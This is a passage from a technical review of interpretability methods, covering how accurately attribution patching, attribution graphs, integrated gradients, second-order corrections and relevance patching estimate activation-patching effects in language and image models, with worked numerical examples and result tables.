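| Neurons, after the activation function | 4–6% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 33–35% |
| Output of a whole MLP layer | 46% |
| Whole residual stream | 42–45% |

These numbers support Nanda's early guess that attribution patching would work for small parts of the model and fail for the whole residual stream. They can't be compared directly with the top-five errors, which use a different denominator, but the effect of a typical head is clearly much easier to estimate than that of an important head on a factual prompt.

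The error also depends on the replacement value. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, the median error for heads was 13.2% when their activations were set to zero and 4.9% when they were replaced with activations from another prompt. This fits the earlier point that the effect of zeroing tends to be harder to estimate. In Pythia-410M the order was reversed, with a median error of 9.4% for zeroing and 13.3% for activations from another prompt.

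### A head that attribution patching ranked 27th

One of the errors concerns L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small), which interpretability researchers already knew. It helps the model detect that a name has appeared twice, which the model needs to do to pick the other name. Across 50 prompts, activation patching measured the head's effect as 0.765, the 7th largest among the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174, less than a quarter of that, and ranked the head 27th.

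Attribution patching's top 15 included 14 of the 15 heads with the largest real effects, its top 20 included 19 of the top 20, and its top 26 included 25 of the top 26. L4H11 was the only head missing each time. A user who patched the first 26 heads on the list would have confirmed nearly the whole circuit with no sign that a major component was missing. Patching the next one would have found it.

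Zhang and Wang suggest that attribution patching tends to underestimate the effects of heads with large activations, because swapping the names produces a large patch difference in these heads. Their second-order correction raises the estimate only to 0.404, about 40% of the way to the true effect. The curvature at the base run therefore accounts for less than half of the error, and the rest comes from how the curve bends further along the path.

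### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang's evidence for their central claim, that the error arises mainly downstream of the patched part, comes from MLP neurons. For a neuron with pre-activation z and activation function f, they compared the metric's second derivative with respect to z, which reflects the curvature of the whole network, with f″(z), which reflects the curvature of the activation function alone. Across three model families, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two curvatures was 0.04. When they used f″(z) to correct the estimates, the errors exceeded 750%.

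That comparison leaves out a factor. If a = f(z) is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = M″(a) · f′(z)² + M′(a) · f″(z).

The neuron's own nonlinearity contributes M′(a) · f″(z) to the metric's second derivative, not f″(z) alone. Suppose the neuron's output is z² and the metric is ten times that output. Then f″(z) is 2 but the metric's second derivative is 20, even though the rest of the network is linear. M′(a) also differs between neurons, which by itself could push the correlation towards zero.

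Other results in the same paper suggest that the activation function causes most of the error for neurons. Estimates taken before and after a neuron's activation function differ only in whether they pass through it. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% before it and 6.2% after it. Zhang and Wang also tested neurons in layer 23, the last layer of Pythia-410M. With a raw logit as the metric, only the activation function and the final normalization lie between z and the metric, and the error was still 33.3%.

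The claim is better supported for attention heads. A head's output goes straight into a matrix multiplication, with no nonlinearity of its own, so any error in its estimate must come from further downstream, as it does for L4H11.

Zhang and Wang use the finding to argue that earlier remedies, including AtP\*, must fall short because they rely on local curvature. But AtP\* as Kramár and colleagues defined it doesn't rely on local curvature, because its correction recomputes the softmax exactly and uses no second derivative.

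Zhang and Wang's experiment is also weak evidence of how well AtP\* works on queries and keys, the components it was designed for. The original correction changes only the scores of queries and keys, but Zhang and Wang tested their own version, which they describe as linearizing the softmax in the backward pass, on head outputs and neurons. It reduced the median error for head outputs from 4.4% to 2.9%.

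A weaker form of the objection applies, because AtP\* still treats everything after the softmax as linear. If a patched query moves a head's attention to another token, and the head's new output has a strongly nonlinear effect on later layers, the estimate will be wrong. An experiment to measure this error would have to patch queries and keys, recompute the softmax as Kramár and colleagues do, and compare the estimated effect sizes with the real ones.

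### Gradients at the base and at the midpoint

Part of the error comes from taking the slope at one end of the path between the two activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* tests taking it at the midpoint instead. The experiments replace the whole residual stream at the last token after the last layer, where the true effect is known exactly because it equals the effect of swapping the entire prompt. With midpoint gradients, the median error was between 0.05% and 3.8%, depending on the model.

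Most of the test sets contain every pair of prompts in both directions. On these sets, theory predicts that moving from the base to the midpoint will halve the error and reverse its sign. The two errors had opposite signs in 880 of the 882 cases where neither was zero, and the median ratio of the midpoint error to the base error was −0.52.

For example, suppose the metric is a³ and the activation a changes from 1 to 3, so the true effect is 27 − 1 = 26. The slope at 1 gives an estimate of 3 × 2 = 6, and the slope at 3 gives 27 × 2 = 54. Averaging the estimates from both patching directions gives 30, which is 4 too high. The slope at the midpoint gives 12 × 2 = 24, which is 2 too low.

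The average has a small error even though the individual estimates are poor. Attribution patching is ordinarily run in only one direction, which would give 6 or 54. The test is also easy because only the final normalization and a matrix multiplication come after the patch. The estimates were noticeably less accurate for Gemma-2-9B, which also caps its logits with a nonlinear function.

The linear theory did worse inside the network. The experiments used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in the residual stream and swaps only the component of the activation along that direction. Gradients can predict the largest effect any single direction could have at a given site, but at 4,894 sites at least one trained direction exceeded that prediction, mostly by changing where later heads attend.

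### What the 0.90 under frozen attention measures

The figure mentioned earlier, that 0.90 of a patch's effect survives when attention is frozen, comes from the same paper. It covers 18,221 sites in six models with up to 1 billion parameters. Each site is one region of the sentence at one layer, and each patch replaces the whole residual stream at the region's last token. The figure is the total effect of these patches with all later attention patterns held at their base-run values, divided by their total effect without freezing.

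The figure compares totals, so it is a poor guide to a typical site. If one site has an effect of 10 and keeps 9.9 of it, while ten other sites have effects of 0.1 each and lose them entirely, the total falls from 11 to 9.9 and the ratio is again 0.90.

Freezing attention left 0.61 of the total effect for swaps along trained directions at the same sites. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B was given a film review, and patching the whole residual stream at a verb moved the answer 9% as much as changing the entire review did. Swapping one trained direction at that verb moved it 86% as much, and freezing attention removed nearly all of the difference. A feature in an attribution graph is also a single direction, so the 0.90 may be too high for graphs, though the 0.61 may be too low because the training selected directions for their large effects.

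### The case that gradient scores usually match

Many researchers would consider these failures unrepresentative. Heimersheim and Nanda observe in their practical guide that patching often behaves approximately linearly, and the median errors of 4% to 7% for heads are consistent with this.

The strongest evidence that attribution patching is accurate comes from sparse autoencoder features. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 Small on the names task, and found correlations of 0.9999 and 0.9996 between estimated and real effects. Attribution patching badly misjudged L4H11 on the same task and model. It probably does better on features because patching a feature makes a much smaller change than patching the output of an important head, and the quadratic error shrinks faster than the estimate as patches get smaller.

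The favourable view is well supported for small parts, at least in small language models. Support is weaker for the parts with the largest effects, and the view needs to be checked again for each model. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared attribution and activation patching in two models that control robots using camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction, for instance by replacing a noun with a synonym or "left" with "right", and patched the attention output of whole layers. The metric was the error between the predicted movement and a recorded demonstration.

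In GR00T N1.7, attribution patching's estimates followed the real effects closely, with a correlation of 0.946 and a rank correlation of 0.972. In π0.5, the correlation was 0.089 and the rank correlation was 0.097, neither distinguishable from zero. Attribution patching underestimated the effects of most layers in π0.5, especially the early ones, which have the most nonlinear steps after them.

Some estimates for π0.5 had the wrong sign. When the altered instruction reversed a direction, attribution patching estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013 for four of the layers, while the real effects ranged from about −0.05 to −0.35. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that a threshold or saturation is the cause. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation only to 0.25 and left the ordinary correlation at about 0.10, so these instructions don't account for all of the error. GR00T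 and π0.5 differ in too many ways to say which difference matters, and a user could not have predicted the poor results for π0.5 from the good results for GR00T.

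## How far attribution graphs are from the model they describe

The edges of an attribution graph are exact for the local replacement model, in which attention patterns and normalization scales stay fixed. To test how well a graph describes the original network, a researcher has to change something in it and compare the result with the graph's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues ran three such tests when they introduced the method, but each test also kept part of the original network fixed.

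### Removing a feature that writes to many layers

A cross-layer feature is harder to remove than a neuron, because it doesn't exist in the original model and contributes to the MLP outputs of many layers. Subtracting its contribution at each layer as the model runs can remove the same contribution twice. Suppose a feature contributes 2 to the MLP output in layer 2 and 3 in layer 3, and that the original layer 3 produces its 3 only when the 2 is present. Subtracting the 2 also eliminates the 3, and subtracting the feature's contribution to layer 3 then removes another 3, so the total change is −8 instead of −5.

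Constrained patching avoids this. The experimenter chooses a range of layers, takes their MLP outputs from an unmodified run, subtracts the feature's contribution from each, and holds the outputs at the resulting values. In the example, a range covering layers 2 and 3 gives a change of −5. MLP layers after the range run normally, so their outputs can change in response. Ameisen and colleagues also hold all attention patterns at their values from the unmodified run.

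The measured effect depends on where the range ends. A short range removes only part of what the feature writes, while a range that reaches the last layer prevents any MLP layer from responding to the change. On the acronym prompt described earlier, the "Analytics" features act on the output mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13, then shrink as the range extended into the layers that carry the effect. In the acronym study, they used the end layer that gave the largest effect on the output.

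### Comparing influence with ablation

Two of the tests use the influence scores from the pruning calculation as the graph's prediction. That calculation converts the weights of the edges entering each node to positive shares that sum to one, then adds up all paths from one node to another to get each score.

To test influence on the output, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence between the output probabilities before and after. They compared its logarithm with the logarithms of three predictors: the feature's influence on the logits, its direct edge to the logit, and its activation. Logarithms suit this comparison because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the logits, which gives a straight line on logarithmic scales. Influence correlated most strongly with the measured effect, followed by the direct edge and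 then the activation. This ranking is a good reason to follow paths of several steps, but it doesn't show how accurate the best predictor is.

The other test covered influence between features, again on 20 prompts. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature over three layers, starting with its own, and recorded how much the activation of each later feature changed relative to its original value. The Spearman correlation (the ordinary correlation calculated on ranks) between influence and the size of this change averaged 0.72. The three graphs they plotted contained relatively few false negatives, which are pairs with a low influence but a large real effect.

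Some of the gap between 0.72 and a perfect correlation comes from the influence score itself. If the earlier feature with inputs of +5 and −4 has a threshold of zero, removing the +5 switches it off, a change of 100%. Removing the −4 raises its activation from 1 to 5, a change of 400%. The influence score ranks the +5 higher because it has the larger share, so the order is wrong even though both edges are exactly right. The score can also be high for a source whose positive and negative paths to a target cancel.

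The patching range also lowers the correlation. A feature in layer 2 may write to every layer up to a target in layer 12. Influence includes all of those writes, but the ablation removes only the ones in layers 2 to 4. Ameisen and colleagues call this choice of range arbitrary.

### Why direct edges pass the test

Other pairs raise the correlation but provide little information about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues warn that direct edges between features are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen.

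Suppose feature A is in layer 3, feature B is in layer 5, the edge from A to B is 1, and B's pre-activation is 3. The experimenter removes A's contribution to the MLP outputs of layers 3 and 4 and holds the rest of those outputs fixed. The only change that reaches B's input is the loss of the vector A wrote, carried along the residual stream and through attention heads with fixed patterns. The experimenter then reads B by taking the dot product of its encoder vector with the normalized stream. This repeats the calculation that produced the edge, so B's pre-activation falls from 3 to 2, apart from any change in the normalization denominator. The same would happen if A and B were random vectors with no role in the model.

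The next link does test the graph against the model. Suppose the graph also has an edge from B to a feature C in layer 8. Layer 5 of the original model contains neurons rather than feature B, and when the layer's input changes, those neurons may or may not change its output as a weaker B would. If they do, C falls as predicted. If the transcoder describes the layer badly, C may not change at all. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the effects on C and on the model's output as the informative part of the experiment.

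The correlation of 0.72 includes pairs with near targets and pairs with distant ones. For targets one or two layers after the source, the patching range covers every MLP layer in between, so the ablation can only confirm the direct edge. Separate correlations for near and distant targets would show how much of the 0.72 depends on these easy cases.

### Making the same change in both models

The third test does not use influence scores. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change at one token position in the local replacement model and the original model, ran both forward, and subtracted each model's unperturbed activations from its perturbed ones. At every later layer, this gives a vector u for the change in the original model and a vector v for the change in the replacement model.

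The test used three kinds of change: adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, adding a random direction, and altering an upstream feature. The paper describes the last as closest to what happens in normal use. The replacement model is most sensitive to encoder vectors, and a random direction may fall where there is little activity. The transcoders ran normally during the test, so inactive features could switch on. An attribution graph leaves those features out, so it can be less accurate than this test suggests.

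One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between u and v was about 0.8 and the normalized mean squared error was about 0.4. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two vectors, while the squared error also depends on their lengths. If r is the length of v divided by the length of u, and the error is measured relative to the squared length of u, then

error = 1 + r² − 2r · cos(u, v).

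With a cosine of 0.8, the error is at least 0.36, and it is exactly 0.4 when the two vectors have the same length. The reported averages are therefore consistent with a replacement model that, after one layer, gets the size of the change about right but its direction wrong by about 37 degrees.

The predicted direction became gradually less accurate over further layers, but Ameisen and colleagues call the errors in size potentially catastrophic. If the cosine has fallen to 0.7 and the predicted change v is three times as long as the actual change u, the error is 1 + 9 − 4.2 = 5.8. A prediction in roughly the right direction can therefore be less accurate than predicting no change, which would give an error of 1. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the replacement model predicts effects reasonably well for a few layers and much less well many layers later.

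Larger transcoders reconstruct the model's activations better, but they did slightly worse on direction and had larger errors in size. Single-layer and cross-layer transcoders gave similar cosines. The single-layer ones had lower squared error after one layer, but in the largest versions their error then grew slightly faster than that of the cross-layer ones.

### Which approximation causes the error

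Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators cause the errors in size. With fixed denominators, a change that lengthens the residual stream isn't dampened as it is in the original model. These errors can compound across layers. If each layer made the change 20% too large, it would be about 2.5 times its correct size after five layers. A wrong denominator also multiplies a layer's whole input by the same factor, which fits the finding that sizes were less accurate than directions.

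This can't be the full explanation, because the denominators are frozen in the same way regardless of transcoder size. If larger transcoders make the errors worse, the transcoders must also contribute, perhaps by producing changes that fixed denominators fail to dampen.

Frozen attention didn't contribute to these errors, because Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns in the original model too. A head that would have attended to different tokens after the change couldn't do so in either model. The cosine of 0.8 therefore measures agreement with a network whose attention is frozen, and agreement with the ordinary network could be considerably lower.

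The table shows which errors could affect each comparison. It is based on the assumption that the original model recalculated its normalization denominators during the ablations, because constrained patching is described as fixing only attention patterns and MLP outputs.

| Source of error | Influence compared with ablation | Replacement model compared with original |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect transcoders | Yes, after the first link | Yes |
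| Frozen attention | No | No |
| Frozen normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Unsigned influence scores | Yes | No |

An experiment could separate the first three sources by unfreezing one operation at a time. Each network would use either transcoders or the original MLP layers, fixed or recalculated attention, and fixed or recalculated denominators. These choices give eight networks, ranging from the local replacement model to the original model. The experimenter would make the same change in all eight and record its signed effect on one logit, which avoids using influence scores.

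For example, suppose the logit changes by 18 in the local replacement model and by 10 in the original. If recalculating the denominators reduces the 18 to 12, also recalculating attention reduces it to 11, and restoring the MLP layers reduces it to 10, then normalization caused 6 of the 8 points of error in that order. A different order could give different shares, because attention scores depend on the normalized stream, so all eight networks are worth running. Repeating the experiment with smaller changes would also show whether an error comes from a wrong slope or from curvature, because only an error from curvature shrinks as a share of the effect.

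The frozen-attention experiments described earlier, from *Whose Effect Is It?* and from Kamath and colleagues, cover part of this and suggest that the omitted error is sometimes large.

### Ablations in an unmodified image model

*DifFRACT*, which applies attribution graphs to image generators, tested its graphs without freezing the original model. It mainly studies FLUX.1[schnell], which turns noise into a picture in four steps and processes the text prompt and the image in two linked streams. It uses single-layer transcoders, so removing a feature only requires subtracting one vector from one MLP output, and constrained patching is unnecessary.

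The test used 86 graphs, each of which explains one target feature in either the image stream or the text stream. In each graph, it took the 30 features with the most influence on other features. It removed them one at a time from the original model, at a single position, and measured the change in the pre-activation of each of the others. Apart from the subtracted vector, the model ran unmodified, which implies that it recalculated its attention patterns and normalization denominators. A direct edge could therefore fail if the removal changed where the model attended. These are the correlations between influence and the size of the real change:

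| Target's stream | Graphs | Mean Spearman | Lowest to highest Spearman | Mean Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 51 | 0.68 | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Text | 35 | 0.55 | 0.32 to 0.73 | 0.74 |

*DifFRACT* describes the figure for image targets as comparable to Anthropic's 0.72, while noting that the two tests are not identical. The models, transcoders, choice of features and method of removal all differ, so the small difference between the figures doesn't measure the loss of accuracy from freezing attention. Measuring that loss would require rerunning the same ablations with the attention patterns fixed. The result shows that influence scores from a frozen graph can still rank effects fairly well when attention is free to respond, but the graphs came from the paper's own case studies and aren't a random sample.

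The Pearson correlations are higher because a few high-influence pairs dominate them. Among pairs with similar, lower influence, the real effects often differed by a factor of ten or more. A user can therefore rely more on a graph's strongest links than on the ranking of the weaker ones.

In these tests, the graphs for text targets were more complete than those for image targets but predicted the effects of ablations less accurately. Features accounted for 84% of a text target's pre-activation on average, excluding constant terms, and error nodes accounted for 3.5%. For image targets, the shares were 46% and 30%.

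The same thing happened across models. *DifFRACT* also replaced every MLP layer it studied with a transcoder, generated images, and compared them with the originals in the model's internal image representation. The model whose outputs survived this best had the least accurate graphs for image targets:

| Model | Output similarity with transcoders (mean cosine) | Median Spearman in ablation test |
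|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the targets for the first model were chosen differently from those for the other two. But the figures don't support the idea that a transcoder that reproduces the output well also yields a faithful graph.

### What successful steering adds

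Most published checks on attribution graphs are steering experiments, which suppress or amplify a group of features and look for the predicted change in the output. Ameisen and colleagues describe their own as "very coarse". They usually changed several features at once, and often had to set them to negative multiples of their original values because setting them to zero did too little. On the acronym prompt, multiplying the single feature for continuing with an "A" by −5 affected the output, but reversing its sign had almost no effect.

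In the earlier addition example (36 + 59), the model answered 98 after the 6 was suppressed, as if it had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading too much into such numbers. The experiment supports the claim that a separate route computes the last digit, but it doesn't show that the edges have the right sizes.

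*DifFRACT* compares features chosen from an attribution graph with features chosen without one, a comparison that steering experiments need. FLUX tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for white. The experiment suppressed a feature for red together with three other features, on eight prompts of this kind with 30 random seeds each. When the other three came from an attribution graph, 82.1% of the images showed the requested colour, against 76.7% when they were the features most often active along with the red one. This difference was not statistically significant, so the 82.1% alone would have looked like much stronger evidence for the graph than it is. Suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object in fewer images, 13.8% against 21.7%. On FLUX.1[dev], with a vision-language model as the judge, the graph's features did clearly better on both measures.

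### Replications on open language models

The review by Lindsey and colleagues describes attribution graphs for several small open models and reports that they reproduced many of the original findings. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Google's Gemma 2 2B first activates features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin", although some paths also go straight from Dallas to Austin. Llama 3.2 1B has features that track where clauses end. Intervening on them changes how the model continues an ambiguous fragment such as "Because the suspect changed the file".

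In other cases, it is unclear whether a mechanism belongs to the model or to the transcoder. Goodfire studied GPT-2 on a Greater-Than prompt about a war that began in 1711. Its graph contained features that are active only for input years ending close to 11, and one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. The graph differs from an earlier account of the same behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrow features probably result from training transcoders to be sparse.

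Addition poses a similar problem. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs show features for particular combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structure, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. A transcoder could then match the model on every prompt and still misrepresent how the model adds.

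The review compares transcoders on GPT-2 by their replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error nodes. On one example prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, the score was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with single-layer ones. The score is computed from the graph alone, so it measures how much of the graph has an explanation, not whether the explanation is right. It also does not always improve when other measures of quality do. When Lindsey and colleagues trained the transcoders further to bring the replacement model's outputs closer to GPT-2's, the outputs moved closer but the replacement score did not improve.

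Many of the graphs from these replications had too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. Ameisen and colleagues had the same trouble with a prompt that asked for malware in scrambled spelling, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

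## Correcting the estimates and what each correction costs

A linear estimate can be inaccurate when the slope at the base run differs from the slope along the rest of the path between the two activations. To correct this, researchers have tried measuring the slope at more points, adding a term for the curvature at the base run, and changing the derivatives of particular operations.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

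Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017 as a way of scoring a network's inputs. For a single part of a language model, the score is

IG = δ · ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) dt,

where t runs from 0 at the base activation to 1 at the replacement. Integrating a slope along a path gives the difference in height between its ends, so this score equals M(a + δ) − M(a), the true effect of the patch. A program has to replace the integral with an average over a limited number of points, which brings back some error.

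In the earlier sigmoid example, the attention score s falls from 6 to −2. The true change in the weight is −0.878, and the gradient estimate is −0.020. Dividing the path into four equal segments and measuring the slope at each midpoint (s = 5, 3, 1 and −1) gives 0.007, 0.045, 0.197 and 0.197. Multiplying their average by −8, the change in s, gives −0.890, which is within 2% of the true effect.

Each part of the model needs its own path, with a forward and backward pass at every point. Zhang and Wang calculate that ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task, and they call the method infeasible at this scale. But activation patching takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt to cover every head, and they needed those passes anyway to measure the true effects. Using a separate path for each part is therefore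 a poor substitute for activation patching, since it takes more compute and is less exact. It can still be used to divide the effect of one patch among the elements of the patched activation.

### One path for the whole input

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, made path averaging affordable by using the same path for every part. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), scores the connections between components. It blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in m different proportions and runs the model on each blend. With x and x′ as the clean and corrupted embeddings, the score of the connection from component u to component v is

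(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_{k=1}^{m} ∇_v L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)).

Here z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the two prompts, and ∇_v L is the gradient of the loss (the metric with its sign reversed) with respect to v's input. Hanna and colleagues set m to 5, so scoring every connection takes up to five times as long as attribution patching. In the sigmoid example, the formula's five points would give −0.779. This is less accurate than the estimate from the four midpoints because the formula includes the clean end of the path, where the slope is nearly zero, and leaves out the corrupted end.

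Blending also solves the KL divergence problem described earlier, because the metric's gradient isn't zero on a blend of the two prompts.

On a shared path, all the components change together, so EAP-IG doesn't estimate the effect of patching one of them alone. The AND and OR gates from the discussion of noising and denoising show the difference. Let A and B both go from 1 on the clean prompt to 0 on the corrupted one, in proportion to the blend, and average over many points:

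| Gate | True effect of patching A | Path for A alone | One path for the whole input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the AND gate, A × B, the slope with respect to A is B, which averages 0.5 as both components fall from 1 to 0. For the OR gate the slope is 1 − B, which also averages 0.5. A and B therefore each score −0.5 in both gates, and their scores sum to −1, the effect of corrupting both. Using the shared path detects the redundant pair in the OR gate, which patching one component at a time misses, but it halves the score of A in the AND gate, where patching A alone gives −1.

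Hanna and colleagues measured a circuit's faithfulness by replacing the activations on all connections outside it with corrupted ones and checking how much of GPT-2 Small's performance remained. On six tasks, the EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as those from attribution patching. Circuits chosen by real activation patching were sometimes more faithful than both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that EAP-IG also has the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery. Faithfulness is a good test of which connections to keep, but it doesn't show whether a connection's score matches the size of its effect.

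### Adding the curvature

Attribution patching drops the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang put it back:

estimate = ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The matrix H of second derivatives is far too large to compute in full, but the formula only needs its product with δ. The program calculates the gradient g, takes the dot product g·δ, and differentiates that number with respect to the activation, which gives Hδ with one more backward pass. On Pythia-410M, the whole calculation took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

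In the sigmoid example, the second derivative at s = 6 is −0.00245. Half of that times 8² is −0.079, and adding this term changes the estimate from −0.020 to −0.098. The corrected estimate is still 11% of the true effect, because the curve's slope and curvature are both tiny at the base run.

Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and applies the correction at the start of each one:

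estimate = Σ_{k=1}^{K} [ ∇M(a_{k−1})·δ/K + δᵀH(a_{k−1})δ / (2K²) ], with a_{k−1} = a + (k − 1)δ/K.

The remaining error is at most proportional to 1/K². Four steps, starting at s = 6, 4, 2 and 0, give −0.949, which is 8% too large. They take eight backward passes, while the four midpoint gradients came closer with only four. For a short step of length s, the midpoint estimate has an error of about M‴s³/24, where M‴ is the third derivative, compared with M‴s³/6 for the second-order formula. When the metric was a³ and a went from 1 to 3, the true effect was 26. The midpoint estimate was 24, and the second-order estimate is 18.

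The single-step correction has one advantage over midpoints. It uses only the base run, so a program can calculate it for all parts together. But the result then includes interactions between them. If every part has its own patch difference, the shared calculation gives part i the correction

½ δ_iᵀ Σ_j H_ij δ_j,

and only the term with j = i belongs to patching part i alone. For the AND gate on the clean run, the gradient estimate for A is already exact at −1. The shared correction adds 0.5 and makes it −0.5, the same as the score from one path for the whole input. Removing the interactions requires a separate second-order calculation for each part, which takes more compute than actually patching it.

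It is unclear which version produced Zhang and Wang's results. They count backward passes per head, which suggests a separate calculation for each head. By that count, five second-order steps need as many passes as ten-point integrated gradients, yet they ran the five steps on Llama-3.1-8B and called integrated gradients infeasible there. That only makes sense if they batched the steps, and in their appendix they attribute the method's speed to batching. The reported accuracy and speed may therefore come from different calculations.

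### A score that warns of bad estimates

The quadratic term can also show which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M(a)·δ|,

the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. Despite its name, a high value means that the estimate is unreliable. They recommend a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3. In the sigmoid example, R is 0.079 / 0.020, or about 4, so a user would know that the estimate of −0.020 was suspect even though one correction barely improves it. For L4H11, the head that attribution patching ranked 27th, R was 1.32.

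The score R measures curvature only at the base run, so it can miss large errors. Suppose an attention weight is the sigmoid of s, and a patch raises s from 0 to 8. The weight rises from 0.5 to almost 1, but the gradient estimate of that increase is 0.25 × 8 = 2, about four times the true effect. R is zero despite this error because the sigmoid has no curvature at s = 0.

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. The score worked much better once they set aside the quarter of components with the smallest patch differences. In each of the other quarters, it ranked a randomly chosen bad estimate above a good one more than 97% of the time.

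Correcting only the flagged components saves compute but can give up much of the benefit. In another test with the same threshold, Zhang and Wang flagged 7% of components in Pythia-410M, and correcting them lowered the median error by 10%. In Gemma-2-2B, they flagged 19% and lowered the median error by 30%. With a threshold of 0.1 on the names task in GPT-2 Small, they got 97% of the benefit of correcting every head with 28% of the compute.

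### Changing the backward rules

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the patch difference but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique passes a model's output back through the layers under rules meant to keep the total constant. Relevance patching (RelP) needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. These are the rules for the main operations:

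| Operation | Rule | Used in their experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Freeze the denominator | Yes |
| GELU or SiLU activation function | Write it as x · g(x) and freeze g(x) | Yes |
| Product of two activations in a gated MLP | Halve the gradient | In models with gates |
| Attention weights | Freeze | No |

The tested version therefore freezes normalization, as an attribution graph does, but still sends gradients through the attention softmax. Arora and colleagues used the same name for a version that stops gradients through queries and keys, so users have to check which version a program implements.

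For activation functions, RelP replaces the slope at the base run with the slope of the line from the origin to the base run's point on the curve. This is exact when a patch sets the neuron's pre-activation to zero. For the GELU neuron discussed earlier, whose pre-activation rises from −1 to 2, the true change in output is 2.11 and the gradient estimate is −0.25. RelP gives 0.16 × 3 = 0.48, which has the right sign but is much too small.

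Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the scores with activation patching on 100 prompts of the names task in eight models. The table shows the correlations for five of them, with attribution patching first and RelP second:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
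| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons across the eight models. The gains for the residual stream are consistent with Kramár and colleagues' argument that freezing the denominator helps with large patches, but the experiment also changed the rule for activation functions, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP's correlations were still only 0.55 to 0.62. All of these results come from a single task, and Pearson correlation doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size.

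In a separate test on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits of sparse autoencoder features that were about as faithful as those from ten-point integrated gradients, and it used far less computation.

Splitting relevance between the factors of a product can make a score depend on how a programmer writes the formula. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the inputs 2, 3 and 4 are multiplied to get 24, and the relevance of each product is split equally between its two factors. Written as (2 × 3) × 4, the inputs score 6, 6 and 12. Written as 2 × (3 × 4), they score 12, 6 and 6. Gradient times activation correctly gives each input 24, because setting any one of them to zero removes the whole 24.

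EAP-IG and RelP often select different components. Across six tasks and five models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a mean rank correlation of 0.36 between their scores. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components. This disagreement doesn't show which correction is better, because EAP-IG and RelP measure different things and a model can have several adequate circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task and found that circuits with different connections worked about equally well on one another's inputs.

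### How much the corrections help

Zhang and Wang's comparison of corrections uses the error on the five most important heads, the same measure as their results for uncorrected attribution patching. These are some of the settings they tested:

| Setting | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients, ten points | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 54.7% |
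| Names, Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 34.1% |
| Names, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – | 30.6% |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 Small | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% | 41.4% |
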